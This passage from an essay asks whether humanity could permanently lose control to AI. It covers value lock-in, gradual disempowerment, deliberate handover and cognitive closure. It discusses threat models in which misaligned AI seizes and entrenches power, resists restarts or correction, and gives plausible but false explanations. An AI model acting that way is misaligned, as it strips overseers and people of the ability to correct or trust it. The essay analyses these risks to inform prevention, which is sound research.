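The argument also assumes that the institution's AI systems reliably share its goals, since perfect memory is no use if they ignore it. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be possible with enough time and effort. Developers could test AI systems in many simulated situations, and perhaps read their thoughts directly. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of the argument than about the part on storage. They add that if alignment fails, misaligned AI would probably rule the world instead, which could also permanently disempower people.

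That last step needs more support, because misaligned machines would also have trouble passing their goals on to successors. They could put off building successors until they had solved the problem, but their order might be fragile in its early years, when people would be best able to exploit that weakness.

The other large assumption is that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. How it would get that power is a separate question. It would then have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for space to start one. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be affordable even if every person had a separate AI watching them, and they suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so watching one person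 constantly for a year would have cost about $88,000. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between $300 and $15,000.

Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Ord estimates the risk that one destroys civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one such disaster every million years on average. The most likely causes are pandemics, which do not infect machines, and asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, which do most of their damage by blocking sunlight. Machines with nuclear power or large stores of energy could survive until the dust cleared.

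The authors are less confident about longer periods. They are most confident that an order could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by remaining completely static. Lasting many billions of years would require leaving Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. They think there is at least a 20% probability that a trillion-year order is feasible, and that it is more likely than not if no alien civilisation interferes.

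### How fast the chance of recovery has to fall

Some arithmetic with invented numbers helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that people have a 1% chance of regaining control each year, and that this chance never changes. The chance that they are still waiting after 1,000 years is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

Recovery is almost certain. People who say that every regime falls in the end are reasoning roughly like this.

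Now suppose that the yearly rate starts at 5% but halves every ten years as the machines strengthen their position. If the rate falls smoothly, all the future yearly rates add up to 0.05 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.72, and the chance that people never regain control is

e^(−0.72) ≈ 49%

People start with five times the chance of regaining control that they had in the first example, yet about half the time they never regain it. About four-fifths of the recoveries come in the first 20 years. The result depends heavily on how quickly the recovery rate falls. If the rate halved every 50 years, the chance of never recovering would be only about 3%, and if it halved every two years, that chance would be about 87%.

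The loss could be permanent only if the yearly chance of recovering control fell fast enough for the sum over all future years to be finite, much as the sum of Ord's generation times had to be finite for a singularity. Suppose the chance is 5% at the start, 2.5% after ten years, 1.7% after 20 and 1.25% after 30, and keeps falling towards zero in the same way. The sum then grows without limit, so people would be certain to recover control eventually, although there is a one in ten chance that they would still be waiting after 1,000 years.

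Uncertainty about the yearly chance of recovery also matters. If that chance is equally likely to be 1% forever or zero forever, the probability of never recovering is one half. Averaging the two gives 0.5% a year, which would wrongly imply that recovery is almost certain within a few thousand years. Someone who is unsure whether machine rule would have any weak points therefore can't conclude from the average that it must end.

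Finnveden and colleagues describe a process that would make the rate fall. An institution could invest enough to last a few decades and use that time to learn how to last for centuries, so it would not have to be perfectly stable from the beginning. The objections to lock-in are mostly reasons to think that this process would stall and some chance of change would always remain.

### Drift in what the goals mean

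In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson argues that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, but their values often change greatly. Software never dies, yet it "consistently rots". He sees many good reasons to doubt that an AI system would keep its values separate, where new knowledge could not affect them.

*AGI and Lock-in* does not depend on such a compartment. It accepts that an AI system's values might be spread through its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, and that learning could therefore change them. It proposes that the institution keep going back to the stored original. When a difficult case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy and tells it only what it needs to know. Other copies receive the same facts and arguments in a different order, and all the copies compare their judgements. Copies that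 know less supervise those that know more, and raise an alarm if one of them seems to have abandoned a rule. The institution also returns its ordinary workers to a tested state as often as it can.

This is a good answer to random drift, but it is less convincing when the world has changed so much that the original goal no longer has a clear meaning. Suppose the founders wanted to preserve democracy, and a thousand years later most of the population consists of AI systems that can copy themselves at will. A perfectly preserved mind would have to learn a great deal before it could decide whether each copy should have a vote, and whoever taught it would influence its decision. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their procedure might leave some arbitrariness. If copies of the preserved mind could not agree, a cautious institution could choose a safe option and avoid the subject in future.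 In the extreme, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress to prevent new questions from coming up.

A machine-run order can match its rivals if it keeps learning, but its values may change as it learns. If it stops learning, it can keep its values, but a rival can overtake it more easily. It can avoid this choice only if it has no rivals. The reply to the problem of drift therefore assumes that the order is dominant, which other critics dispute directly.

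### Rivals and distance

Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could remove most sources of change, but sees no particular reason why it would remove competition between societies, an objection Hanson had raised. A government with total control at home could still lose a war. Karnofsky suggests that competition might still end if whoever first automates research gains such a large lead that no one else can compete, if the great powers divide up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. He says he is far from confident about any of this.

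If competition continues, nobody may control the world's direction. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, as it did when farming spread. He argues that a world government, strong coordination between powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent this in principle, and that it is hard to see what else could.

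Competition among AI systems is a strong objection to the idea that one set of values would rule forever. It is a much weaker reason to expect people to regain control, since machine regimes could replace one another while people stayed powerless, as peasants did under successive dynasties. Karnofsky thinks competition could have a predictable result, a galaxy full of whichever digital beings work hardest and fight most aggressively for resources. People would be unlikely to compete successfully with such beings.

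The chance that a machine order collapses is therefore different from the chance that people regain control. Suppose an order has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, but only one collapse in a hundred returns control to people. The chance of recovery within 1,000 years is then about 10%, even though at least one collapse is almost certain in that time. Suppose also that two collapses in a hundred wipe people out, because wars between machines endanger people nearby. Recovery then has only a one in three chance of coming before extinction, however long the process continues.

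Distance might also cause goals to drift. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a central government could not supervise colonies on the far side. Finnveden and colleagues reply that each colony could carry its own error-corrected copy of the original goals, along with agreed rules for settling differences if two colonies met again. This would work as well as the methods for preventing drift at home, except that a colony that went wrong would have no neighbours to correct it. Even if colonies did drift apart, this would not help people on Earth unless a colony came back to free them.

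Hanson also points out that an order that ruled Earth's civilisation would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and says that "forever just isn't at issue here". He is right that the order would not last literally forever, but a billion years is several thousand times as long as our species has existed, and there is no reason to expect that alien competition would return control to humans. For the people living under it, such an order would be irreversible in the sense that matters here.

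### Early choices that are hard to reverse

Lock-in can begin without a takeover. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect automated research to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, forcing people to make a rapid series of decisions that would be hard to undo. They imagine the last century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

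Some of these decisions could stay in force after no one wants to keep them. For example, two countries might sign a treaty and program their automated armies to enforce it, and the armies could continue to do so even after both governments regretted it. A regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. The founders of a world government might write its constitution in a hurry, and that constitution could last for an extremely long time because the government would face no pressure from competing states.

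Space could also make early advantages permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. If defenders have the advantage around other stars, whoever arrives first could keep what they claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse think distance would deter attackers, and that a cloud of dust could destroy a spacecraft arriving at such a speed. They say they know of no standard treatment of the question, so this part of the argument is fairly speculative.

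MacAskill had already argued in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that society is like molten glass, which people can shape now but which may soon set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical blog post, calls the underlying claims contentious: that society is relatively plastic today, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity. The historical pattern is open to dispute, but the mechanisms that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would be new and so do not depend on it. They would work only if the machines enforcing a decision were more loyal to it than people have ever been.

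### Orders that people could still change

Whether a stable order excludes people from control depends on what its rulers want. The methods that could preserve a dictator's wishes could also preserve a rule that people always have the final say. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made in ways its founders endorsed, such as by democratic vote or moral reflection. It could suppress coups and still let voters replace the whole system, so such an order might last a million years without people losing control.

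A misaligned system would be unlikely to arrange things this way, because keeping power helps with almost any goal. People would have to build in the means of recovery beforehand. Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, has proposed several ways to do this for AI systems of roughly human ability. Developers could make a system corrigible, so that it accepts changes to its goals. They could also give it a limited lifespan, schedule regular restarts or add random noise that slowly degrades its performance. The noise would also make the system worse at useful work. All of these methods become less reliable with a superintelligence, and the group notes that scheduled restarts would fail if the system could alter its own design.

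*AGI and Lock-in* describes restarting AI systems from an earlier state as one way an institution can keep its values from changing. A restart would free people only if it interrupted the system's hold on power long enough for someone else to act, or restored a version willing to give up control. If other copies stayed in charge during the restart, it would renew the regime.

People who want to keep the future open may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in later, a problem MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. He favours a long reflection, a stable period of perhaps many centuries in which people work out what they value before they do anything irreversible. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he warned that fixing today's best guesses forever could lock in errors that nobody can see yet. Hanson thinks a long reflection is dangerous because a central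 power strong enough to protect it, or to limit competition between nations, would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under open competition.

Those values could be a human's, since loyal machines could keep a person in power as well as they could a misaligned AI. Strictly speaking, this would not be a loss of human control, since at least one human could still direct the machines. Almost everyone else would be in the same position as under machine rule, except that a human ruler could have a change of heart. A ruler worried about this could bind the machines to their original orders, so that not even the ruler could change them.

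MacAskill and Moorhouse want to make this kind of power hard to acquire by spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and by keeping the best AI available to many parties. Like the built-in expiry dates, these measures would have to be in place before anyone was powerful enough to refuse them.

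## How people could lose control gradually, without a takeover

People could lose influence without a takeover by delegating to AI in many small steps, a process called gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how this might happen even if no AI system ever sought power and each one did what its users asked.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence in a less visible way, because institutions cannot function without them. Companies pay wages and workers spend them, so other companies have a reason to make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they rely on most people obeying most laws voluntarily. Even a dictator needs police, who sometimes refuse to carry out his orders.

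AI could weaken this dependence in the economy, the state and culture at the same time. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there would be much less work to move to. Most people would no longer earn their living mainly from wages, and companies would have less reason to cater to them.

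Some governments already do not need their citizens' money because they live mainly on other income, such as oil revenue. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they tend to be less responsive to everyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. It could also automate its army and police, which would remove the risk of desertion.

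The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to ideas, so harmful ones might spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a short prompt could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The example is weak because people did most of the spreading, but it shows that behaviour can pass between AI systems without anyone designing them to share it.

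The result need not look like a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people own half of all wealth and AI-run businesses that answer to nobody hold the rest. If people's wealth grows by 3% a year and the businesses' wealth by 10%, people's share after 50 years is

1.03^50 / (1.03^50 + 1.10^50) ≈ 3.6%

People would be more than four times as rich as when they started and might not feel that anything had gone wrong. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

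### How each loss makes the next harder to resist

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these institutions have on each other can work against people as well as protect them. Governments can regulate companies and voters can replace governments, but the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape public policy and public attitudes.

A remedy that protects people in one part of society can also weaken their influence in another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depended on their taxes. They could still vote, but the news and advice they used to decide how to vote would increasingly come from AI. Both the income and the vote would therefore rely on institutions that were becoming less dependent on people.

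Competition makes it hard for companies and countries to maintain human oversight of AI. A company that insists on oversight may lose customers to a faster and cheaper rival, and a cautious country may fall behind a reckless one. The same pressure discourages AI companies from slowing down alone. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes Stuart Russell as saying that the head of one such company expects no effective government intervention without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. A gradual loss of control might never include such a disaster, so it might not prompt governments to intervene.

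An intelligence explosion would leave people less time to notice that they were losing control and respond. Suppose that at today's pace AI would take 40 years to displace people from most positions of influence. Voters with an election every four years would have ten chances to change course. If the process ran ten times as fast, they would have one. An explosion could also affect many occupations at once, so workers who lost their bargaining power in one industry could not count on support from another. But institutions may not change as fast as laboratories do, and slow adoption would give people more time to respond.

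### Delegations that people can and cannot take back

Sienicki and Sienicki list conditions for keeping control of a delegated task, and these give a useful test. People can revoke a delegation if they still have the authority to end it, someone or something else to do the work, and an organisation capable of making the change.

The payments company Klarna passed all three parts of the test. It reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Routine queries took under two minutes instead of eleven. But service on unusual cases got much worse, and Chin and colleagues describe how the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. Klarna could reverse course because its managers were still in charge and plenty of people still knew how to do the job.

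Lost skills would make such a reversal slower. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced it to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Among the 1,443 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those examined before the introduction and 22.4% of those examined afterwards.

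A drop of six percentage points is large, but this was an observational study, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of it. The study also did not test whether the doctors would regain their skill after some time without AI, which matters more than the size of the drop for judging whether the loss is permanent.

How people use AI also affects which skills they gain. Chin and colleagues describe research by Randazzo and colleagues (2025) on management consultants. Consultants who worked with AI at every stage, checking and extending its output, became better at using AI. Those who gave it selected subtasks and made the judgements themselves became better at their own field. Those who let it do both the analysis and the evaluation gained neither kind of skill.

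Chin and colleagues add that losing a skill is sometimes harmless. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but they don't need to because they can buy matches. This holds while a substitute is available, but people who want to take a job back from AI would need the skill themselves, because AI is the substitute they can no longer rely on. People might also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and students to invest less in any skill they think AI will soon make worthless.

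The cost of switching is another obstacle. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) compares AI to railways, where early choices of track width shaped whole networks. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges, and the Union's victory sped up the move to a single standard. Changing an entrenched system is expensive, as this example shows, but possible when somebody has enough power and a strong enough reason. Customers who want to leave an AI supplier often have few alternatives. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models in late 2025.

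Competition and bargaining power are more serious obstacles to taking work back from AI than skills or switching costs. Klarna had a commercial reason to bring people back, because they were better at part of the job. If AI were better at all of it, a company that rehired people would pay more for worse work. Its former staff could not force it to rehire them by striking, since it would no longer need them. Cases in which companies took work back because AI had failed are therefore poor evidence of what companies would do if AI were better at the whole job.

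### How far delegation has gone

Most American businesses have not reached this stage. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. These surveys measure how many businesses and employees use AI, not how much authority they give it. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts as a user but has handed over very little authority.

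Labour's share of income is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. They note that it stayed near 60% of US output for over a century. According to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026), employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That year was on track to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929.

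The 60% figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work and the 49.6% figure does not, so the difference between them is not a ten-point fall. The 2026 figure is still a record low, but it does not separate the effect of AI from other reasons for high profits.

These numbers are weak evidence of whether a loss of control would be permanent. Labour's share could fall a long way and recover, or stay level while people lost the ability to run things without AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking more direct signs, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how complex laws become. Those would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back. A more informative test would be for a hospital or tax office to work without AI for a week and record what it could no longer do.

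### Control at the scale of humanity

Chin and colleagues ask what humanity as a whole would need to stay in control. They give four requirements for any person or group. It must be able to set and change its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, which they call requisite variety. And the goals of its parts must fit those of the whole.

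Humanity has no central authority to do any of this, but it sometimes manages anyway. Scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Chin and colleagues use this as their example of a working control loop. It is also a good example of recovery from a worldwide problem caused by many separate decisions.

AI could interfere with each requirement. Humanity's resilience has depended on many institutions that make different mistakes, and a few similar AI models could replace those institutions and make the same mistake everywhere. Recommendation systems could influence which goals people have. In a 2023 experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, which Chin and colleagues cite, turning on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative. The shift remained after they went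 back to a chronological feed.

That effect persisted after its cause was removed. This does not show that it was permanent, since people's opinions keep changing for other reasons. But it points to the most worrying way a gradual loss of control could last, which is that people might stop wanting control back. Chin and colleagues warn that humanity could lose the capacity to set goals as well as to achieve them. People who had come to see a delegation as natural would not reverse it, even if they had the votes and the skills to do so.

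Chin and colleagues mostly recommend going slowly. An organisation can give an AI system more responsibility in small steps, as it would promote an employee, and go back a step when the system does worse than what it replaced. Regulators could place heavier duties on AI companies as society comes to depend on them more, just as they already do with the largest banks. Chin and colleagues also think it may be a strength that bodies such as the United Nations set goals slowly, though an intelligence explosion would make that strength much harder to keep.

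### Property, votes and resistance

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kulveit and colleagues' account leaves out society's reaction. In his view, they describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. He points to the Luddites, textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who later smashed threshing machines. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

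He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries differ so much. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls both companies and public debate. Some countries might keep people in charge, and others could copy them.

This is a strong objection to the idea that people would drift into powerlessness without a fight, but it is less clear that they would win. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, to defend the technology. Resistance is also most effective while institutions still need the people resisting, and a late revolt might face automated police. Even if some countries held back on AI, Kulveit and colleagues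 fear that the strongest economies would belong to the states whose people had the least power.

People could also defend their position without a revolt by owning the AI companies. Their wealth would then grow as fast as the machines' output, and the earlier calculation would not apply. Kulveit and colleagues answer with Millidge's (2025) comparison to England's landed aristocrats, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also need courts and police to enforce their ownership, and they need to understand their businesses well enough to direct them.

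Retired people are a better example for the optimists. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments are careful not to upset them, because they vote. So governments can have reasons to serve people other than needing their labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and human officials run the elections and pay the pensions. Nobody knows whether votes would protect a population in which almost everyone was in the pensioners' position.

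AI could also make institutions better at serving people. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with events, along with faster and more representative forms of democracy. They believe that people can still prevent gradual disempowerment, though they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so. They expect simple limits on AI's influence to work only temporarily, since companies have more reason to get around a limit when it costs them more money.

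### Handing over control on purpose

In November 2026, people at the leading AI companies argued in public about whether humanity should deliberately hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes little sense for people to keep driving once machines are clearly safer. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as having said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

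Amodei rejected the report's account of his views the same day, but Axios stood by its reporting. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as designing a drug. He also said people should keep meaningful supervision over AI that builds its own successors.

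Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman proposed limits on AI and gave human empowerment as a reason both for those limits and for continuing to build AI. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei complained that rivals "repeat slogans" about human control without changing their products.

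The three companies' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. All of them oppose government by AI and sell systems that take over more and more work. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is reasonable, but it does not address the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose influence over government as AI takes over more tasks. Promising to keep people in control without specifying which tasks they should keep does not address it either.

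Some people in the industry seem to expect a handover of control to AI without favouring one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". He thinks people share it because a handover seems inevitable to them, not because they think it would be good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a developer at a large AI company who said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other, which is closer to resignation than consent.

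Real consent could make a transfer of control legitimate, but it would not make the transfer easier to undo. People who later changed their minds would still need the authority, skills and institutions to take control back, and so would their children, who would not have agreed to the transfer. Consent might even make recovery less likely, because people who had chosen the arrangement would be slower to resist it.

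One advantage of transferring control deliberately rather than gradually is that people can set terms before they agree. They could require the arrangement to expire unless voters renewed it, pay some people to keep practising the work, and have those people take over at regular intervals to prove that they still could. A society that delegated one task at a time might never have an obvious occasion to set such terms.

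## Whether a superior mind could be beyond human understanding

People who want to set terms for a handover of control, or to change those terms later, need to know what the machines are doing and why. Some writers think people might never find out, because a superintelligence would be as far beyond them as they are beyond apes or ants.

The claim that a superior mind could be beyond human understanding goes further than Vinge's worry that nobody could predict what such a mind would do. It means that people could not understand the mind's actions even after it explained them. A chess player who cannot predict a grandmaster's move, by contrast, may still understand it once the grandmaster has explained it.

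### Four ways an explanation could fail

Discussions of this subject often treat four different problems as one.

| What goes wrong | Example | Does it bar communication in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| No human could ever grasp the machine's concept | A dog at a lecture on prime numbers | Yes |
| People could grasp it, but following the explanation would take too long | An argument with a trillion steps | No. More time, more people or better tools would help |
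| People can follow the explanation but cannot check that it is true | A forecast based on measurements that only the machine has made | Usually not. People with the right equipment could repeat the measurements |
| The machine could explain but does not want to, or lies | A plausible account that leaves out the real reason | No. A machine with other aims could explain |

Cognitive closure applies only to concepts that no human could ever grasp. The other problems depend on time, equipment and motives, which can change. But a practical barrier that outlasts the people who face it can do as much harm as an absolute one.

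### The case for closure

The most familiar argument that some things are beyond human understanding compares humans with other animals. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) set it out in *The end of science* before criticising it. On this argument, dogs and pigs will never understand prime numbers or the rules of chess, and the human brain evolved just as theirs did. There was no selection pressure for our ancestors to have a brain that could understand the whole universe. The linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism that human understanding has limits.

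In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never allow it to grasp that property or theory. His main example is consciousness, which he thinks is explained by a natural property of the brain that people cannot conceive of. He later suggested that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws that combine the parts, and that consciousness cannot be explained this way.

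The philosopher Jerry Fodor reviewed McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, in a piece titled *Too hard for our kind of mind*. He summarized McGinn's conclusion as being that people are either not smart enough to solve the problem or "smart in the wrong way", and added that the two might come to the same thing. They seem quite different for communication with machines, because more time and better tools might make up for a lack of intelligence but might not help a mind of the wrong kind.

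Fodor had his own, more general argument for closure, which Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, breaks into steps:

1. The human mind has built-in structure. (A brick has none, and a brick cannot believe anything.)
2. Built-in structure limits which thoughts a mind can have.
3. A mind with such limits is closed to some important truths.
4. The human mind is therefore closed to some important truths.

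If this argument is sound, it applies to every mind, so a superintelligence would also have blind spots, which might differ from ours.

Vlerick rejects the third step, because two minds can represent the same thing in different ways. One creature might locate a point by its coordinates, and another by zooming in on smaller and smaller squares of a grid. Neither could think in the other's way, but both could find the point. Similarly, alien scientists might have theories that no human could ever follow, but people might still discover the same facts in their own terms.

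This is a good answer to Fodor but less reassuring about machines. To correct a superintelligence or bargain with it, people need to know how it reasons as well as what the world is like. If it reasoned in a form they could not follow, they would need a translation, and perhaps only the machine could provide one.

### Yampolskiy's argument about AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies these ideas to AI. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that an advanced system could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the accurate explanations it could give. He offers several arguments, which vary in strength.

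One argument that a superior mind could be beyond human understanding is that it might be impossible to compress into a useful explanation. Such an explanation has to be shorter than a complete copy of the system. There are fewer short descriptions than long ones, so some long descriptions, such as those of random data, have no short equivalent. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a model can handle new cases only if it has found regularities in its data, and regularities make compression possible. They also note that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand, so even if a short description exists, it may not help anyone understand the system.

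People rarely understand things by holding every detail in their heads. Physicists understand air pressure, for example, though nobody can track all the molecules in a room. This weakens another argument that a superior mind would be beyond human understanding, which is that a human brain has a limited number of possible states and so could never contain a mind with far more.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If explaining a decision is like proving a statement, some decisions have no explanation. But a machine working in the same formal system could not prove those statements either, so this limit does not create a gap between people and machines.

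His comparison with intelligence tests is closer to the real problem. He writes that no one has scored above 250, so an idea that required a higher score would be out of reach. But the tests measure one person working alone for an hour or two, while people do science in large groups, over generations, with computers.

Much of the disagreement comes from his standard, which requires explanations to be 100% accurate. People have no such explanation of a thunderstorm or of each other. He also accepts that people given infinite time would belong to the same class of computers as the machines, so the barrier he describes is a practical one, though it could be very large.

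### The case that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. Scientific American's *Is science infinite* quotes him as saying that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare his idea to the result that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, so such computers differ only in speed and storage. If minds were like this, a superintelligence would be a faster mind with more memory, and people could eventually understand any particular thought it had.

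Boudry and colleagues use the same comparison, between adding machines and computers, to explain what is wrong with the dog analogy. An adding machine can only add, while a general-purpose computer can run any program. Other animals may be like the adding machine and people like the computer. If so, people crossed a threshold that dogs did not, and a more intelligent machine would be on our side of it.

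Both versions assume that explanation works like computation. Computer scientists can define exactly what it means for one computer to imitate another, but nobody has an equally exact account of what it means for one mind to understand another. Imitation also doesn't guarantee understanding. Given enough time, a person could do all of an AI model's multiplications by hand and get the same answer without learning anything about why the model gave it. Nobody knows whether there is only one threshold to cross, either.

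A less ambitious reply to McGinn is that he underestimates what people can do with help. McGinn remarked that humans are not built to fly, and Vlerick answers that they fly in aeroplanes. Writing, mathematics, instruments and other people extend the mind in the same way. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have concluded that humans, whose brains had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. People now understand it, although human brains have hardly changed since then.

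Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, add that "understanding" can mean either having a true theory of something or intuitively grasping that theory. Physicists predict the behaviour of particles very accurately and still find quantum mechanics baffling. McGinn's evidence is that consciousness baffles people, which shows at most that they lack an intuitive grasp of it. To prove cognitive closure, he would have to show that no possible combination of tools could produce the theory. Boudry and colleagues expect that if there is a limit, progress will take more and more effort rather than stop suddenly. None of the three claim to have ruled closure out.

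The history of science is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only problems that people managed to recognise. If there were ideas that no human could form, nobody would have recorded the failure to form them. The argument that tools can extend human understanding also has a weakness, because the most powerful such tool is now AI, and people who needed one AI to understand another would have to trust the first.

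### Davidson on untranslatable minds

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking makes sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973) treats two speakers as sharing a conceptual scheme if one can translate the other's language. A completely different scheme would then require a language that nobody could translate. But people would need some reason to think it was a language at all, and the best reason would be that they had interpreted part of it. Partial failures of translation make sense only where the two sides agree on enough to show what they disagree about.

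The problem with Davidson's argument is that it infers which thoughts there could be from what people could recognise as thought. Thomas Nagel answered it in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. A philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to deny that any ideas were beyond their reach, and would be wrong. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples, and concludes that his argument relies on an equivocation.

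Davidson's argument is more useful against the idea that a superintelligence would be wholly alien. Today's language models are trained on human writing and used in conversation every day, and people can already interpret much of their output. Any failure of interpretation would probably be partial, and people could say roughly where it began, but it could still cover the most important decisions.

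### Whether AI models have alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to make this a question researchers could answer. They accept that some machine concepts would take people effort to learn, but conjecture that few or none of the concepts vital to a general AI system built from neural networks are alien, meaning that no human could understand them. In the strong form of the conjecture, humans could understand everything important to how such a system behaves, and in the weak form, most of it.

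They offer no arguments for either form of the conjecture. They propose it because interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, could not succeed unless something like it were true. This is a reason to hope that it is true, and to test it. The conjecture assumes that people have plenty of time, good explanations and whatever tools they need, so even the strong form would not help anyone in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

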